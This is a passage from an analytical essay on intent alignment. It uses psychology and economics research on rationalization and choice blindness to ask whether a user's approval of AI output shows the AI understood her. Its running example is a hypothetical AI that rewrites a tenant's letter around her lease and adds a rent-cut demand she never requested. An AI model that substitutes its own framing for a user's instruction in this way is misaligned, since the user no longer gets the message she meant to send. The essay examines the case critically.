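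Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on criteria with more time, because they kept adapting them to the model's output. But six of the nine were using an instruction the researchers had written. People who judge answers to someone else's instruction will naturally start with fewer fixed standards than someone with a pressing need of her own, such as a woman whose son is sleeping in his coat.

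### Learning from one's own behaviour

The psychologist Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that even a reason someone makes up after the event can be useful. A person who rationalizes acts first, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. Psychologists usually present this as an error, but Cushman asks why the mind would have evolved to do it.

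The proposed answer is that much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which do not work by reasoning but have been shaped by evolution, experience and culture to be useful. For example, someone who doesn't know that many snakes are venomous may still recoil from one. If they explain the recoil by deciding that snakes are dangerous, they are wrong about why they moved, because instinct alone made them do it. But the belief is true, and they can use it in other decisions, such as where to let a child play.

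The tenant might gain something this way. Suppose she feels relieved when she reads the lease clause, before she has thought about why. Her relief may come from years of dealing with a landlord who ignores appeals to sympathy, and "he can't ignore a clause he signed" may express that experience well.

But Cushman describes rationalization as "not a discovery, but a fiction", though a useful one. On this account, it constructs new desires rather than uncovering hidden ones. The benefit also depends on the act being the person's own, because the useful information lies in their instincts, norms and habits. The AI decided to put the lease first, so that decision contains no such information about the tenant.

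People can also learn by explaining what others do. Cushman gives the example of a mother in Fiji who sees that other women avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing, infers that they think it is dangerous, and adopts the belief herself. The tenant could reason that the AI has learned from many letters and probably put the lease first because that works. She might learn something about landlords this way, but not what she had meant to say.

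*Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (Stafford, 2020), a reply to Cushman, argues that the effects are mostly small. One of Cushman's main examples is an experiment that tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Stafford calculates that the largest resulting shift in their ratings was about 1%. In two classic studies of cognitive dissonance, the shifts were about 11% and 13%. Stafford does not discuss the swap experiments, some of which found larger changes, but the criticism is a good reason not to assume that people revise their wishes whenever they act.

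### Hearing the wrong word

Speech offers a more literal test of whether people learn what they mean from the result. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) analysed results from 78 Swedish speakers who wore sound-isolating headsets while taking a Stroop test. In this test, participants see words such as "green" in various colours and must name the colour of the letters, ignoring the word. Up to four times, the equipment blocked the sound of a participant's answer and played an earlier recording of their voice instead. Someone who said "grå" (grey) heard themselves say "grön" (green), or the other way round. Participants then saw the question "What did you say?" on the screen.

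When the recording of the inserted word was timed almost perfectly, participants showed some sign of noticing on 32% of trials, and they were rarely certain. Across all trials on which they noticed nothing, they accepted the inserted word as their own 85% of the time. Carelessness does not explain this, because after ordinary trials they correctly repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time.

Lind and colleagues conclude that speakers listen to themselves partly to specify the meaning of what they are saying. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, a related theoretical paper, supports the view of some theorists that the meaning of our words is not always fully clear to us before we say them. If that is true of a word we speak ourselves, it would not be surprising if the tenant needed to see a whole letter before she knew what she meant by "write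 to my landlord".

The conclusion goes against the dominant models of speech, in which a speaker starts with a clear message and checks the words against it. Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Know What We're Saying?*, point out that people hear their own voice mainly through the bones of the head. Lind and colleagues had filtered the recordings to allow for some of the difference between how speakers hear their own voice and how others hear it, but Meekings and colleagues argue that the filtering was insufficient. Lind et al. (2015) responded to this and two other criticisms in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* and stood by their interpretation.

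The problem that matters more for the tenant is that the participants' intention to name the right colour seems to have survived, even though they were misled about what they had said. Some answered the question on the screen with a correction, such as "I mean grey". They wrongly believed they had said "green" but still knew they had meant "grey". Others gave the right answer and explained in an interview afterwards that they had been correcting a slip. Even those who repeated the inserted word were in effect admitting to a mistake, because it was the wrong answer in the test.

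Similarly, the tenant might read the letter and conclude that she must have typed her request badly. She would be wrong about her instruction but would still know what she had wanted. An experiment with colour names can't establish that people discover their meaning as they talk in ordinary conversation, where there is often no correct answer, though perhaps they do.

### Bob and the snowstorm

A change of mind can feel like a discovery even when it comes from a wish not to have been wrong. The economists Eyster, Li and Ridout model this mathematically in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2022). In their main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, and he goes anyway, though he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free.

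In the model, a person makes a first choice, a₁, then learns the state of the world, s (here, the snowstorm), and then makes a second choice, a₂. The function u measures how good the result is by the person's real preferences. The person can also adopt a rationale, v, which is a different but plausible set of preferences. They pick a₂ and v together to maximise:

(1 − γ) × u(a₁, a₂, s) + γ × [v(a₁, a₂, s) − the highest v they could have achieved in state s]

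The first term is the real value of the outcome. The bracketed term measures how far the person's choices fall short of the best available ones, judged by the rationale. It is zero when there is no shortfall and negative otherwise. The weight the person puts on justifying what they have done is γ, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the game is really worth $180 to Bob, and driving through the snow is as bad for him as losing $200. With γ at 0.25, his options look like this:

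| | Real value | Shortfall under the most favourable rationale | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Drive to the game | −120 | 0 | −90 |

If Bob stays at home, he has to admit that he would have been $100 better off without the ticket. If he drives, he can tell himself that the game is worth $300 to him, which would make buying the ticket and going as good as any other option. So he goes, although he is really $20 worse off than if he had stayed at home. In this example, he goes whenever γ is more than one-sixth.

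Bob might say that the snowstorm had shown him how much he loves basketball. This is a distortion under the model's assumption that his real preferences do not change, which anyone who thinks preferences are constructed could reject. But the case of the free ticket is harder to dismiss, because if his enthusiasm appears only when he has paid, he has not simply discovered how much he likes the game.

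This theory is about people's own choices. If Bob had received the ticket free and lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, he would have no decision to justify, and the model predicts that he would stay at home. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which money already spent influenced people much more if they had made the original investment decision themselves. They also cite research on company takeovers. When a takeover had cost more than expected, the buyer was less willing to sell the business later, but this effect was much weaker if the chief executive responsible had stepped down.

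The tenant did not write the letter, so the theory applies to her only through her own acts, such as choosing to use the AI and sending what it wrote. Once she has sent the letter, admitting it was wrong means admitting her own mistake, so a developer should ask her about it before she sends it.

A manager who persuaded a company to buy an AI system and must now rate its work has much more to justify. Eyster and colleagues say their model can also describe employees who influence the standards their employer uses to judge their past decisions.

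### Three questions about what she wanted

Part of the disagreement about discovery arises because "Is this what she wanted?" can refer to three different times. Suppose the tenant's lease comes up for renewal in two months, which she has not thought about while dealing with the boiler:

| Question | Answer | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did she want when she gave the instruction? | A letter about her son | A record from before she saw the draft |
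| What does she accept now? | The letter that leads with the lease and proposes a rent cut | Her "yes" |
| What would she want on reflection? | A short, friendly letter asking for a repair date, because a demand for money might put the renewal at risk | Her view after she has had time and the relevant facts |

Her endorsement directly answers only the second question. She may say "Yes, that's what I wanted" because the letter in front of her seems good, even though the past tense makes it sound like an answer to the first. Intent fulfilment is about the first question, while the definition of intent alignment refers only to what the principal wants and so could fit any of the three.

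The argument from discovery is strongest on the second question. The tenant is entitled to accept a letter that differs from her plan, and an AI that held her to her first idea after she had found a better one would serve her badly. But her acceptance does not show that the AI understood her request. If ten tenants accept letters that differ from what they meant to ask for, the AI has still misread all ten requests. A developer who counts these as successes will overestimate how well the AI follows instructions when nobody checks the result.

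She had never considered a rent cut, so the first question may have no answer on that point. A single letter can therefore fulfil her intent in one respect, fail it in another and settle a third point she had left open.

The third question is a reason not to treat the answer to the second as final. She might accept the letter this afternoon and regret it when she remembers the renewal. Accepting the letter may itself change what she wants, so asking her again later would help only if she had since learned or remembered something relevant.

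### Whether she would have approved the opposite

If reading the letter showed the tenant what she had meant all along, a letter with the opposite emphasis should have seemed wrong to her, such as one in which the AI opened with her son and left the lease until the last paragraph. If she would have endorsed that letter just as readily, her "yes" to the actual one did not depend on discovering what she had meant.

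Swap experiments provide this comparison. Many participants in the Swedish moral survey argued for the reverse of their own answers. The researchers had decided which side these participants would defend, so it would be odd to say that each had discovered a conviction. If Wu's annotators had been comparing each response with a clear idea of what they preferred, they too should have objected far more often. Many of their reasons did still fit their original choice, however.

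The same test helps separate the two kinds of criteria drift. If the model had returned only proper nouns, the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule would have had no reason to, which suggests that they relaxed it because of the model's answers. The participant who wanted to exclude "#Nike" might have held that view whatever the model did.

In ordinary use, the tenant sees only one letter. A developer could ask whether she would have accepted the opposite one, but her answer may be no more reliable than people's predictions that they would notice a swap. Showing her the opposite letter after she has approved the first is not much better, since approving the first may already have affected what she wants.

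A developer could instead randomly give half of a large group of tenants one letter and the other half the opposite letter. Suppose 95% of each half endorse the letter they receive. Then about 5% of all tenants would reject the first letter and about 5% the second, so at least 90% would have endorsed whichever letter they received. If only 60% of each half endorse their letter, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The comparison is therefore most informative when approval is high for both letters, a result that would also most please a developer who looked only at approval rates.

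But the test can mislead when either output would have been acceptable. If the tenant wanted only a firm letter that would get the boiler mended, she would be right to endorse both versions, since both would fulfil her intent. Some participants in the photograph experiment said that their choice had been fifty-fifty, and we can learn little about how well such people know their own minds from their accepting the other picture. The opposite letter therefore has to differ on something the tenant cares about, and to be sure of choosing such a difference, the developer has to ask her what she cares about before she sees either letter.

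Her decision can still be a good one if she fails the test. The letter about the lease may contain a fact she did not know, for example that her landlord has agreed in writing to repair the heating within a week. She might have endorsed the letter about her son because she lacked this information, and still have an excellent reason to endorse the one that includes it. Her decision would then be reasonable even though she had not discovered an earlier intention.

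Passing the test does not prove that she discovered what she meant, either. She might reject the letter about her son because it is clumsy, or because she is embarrassed to see her family's troubles in writing, even though it makes the point she had in mind.

The opposite of a letter can also be hard to define. Researchers can reverse a survey statement by changing "forbidden" to "permitted", but two letters can differ in the order of their arguments, their tone and what they ask for. If the developer reverses only the order and the tenant endorses both versions, she may not mind which argument comes first. She might still have refused to send either version if it had left out the rent cut.
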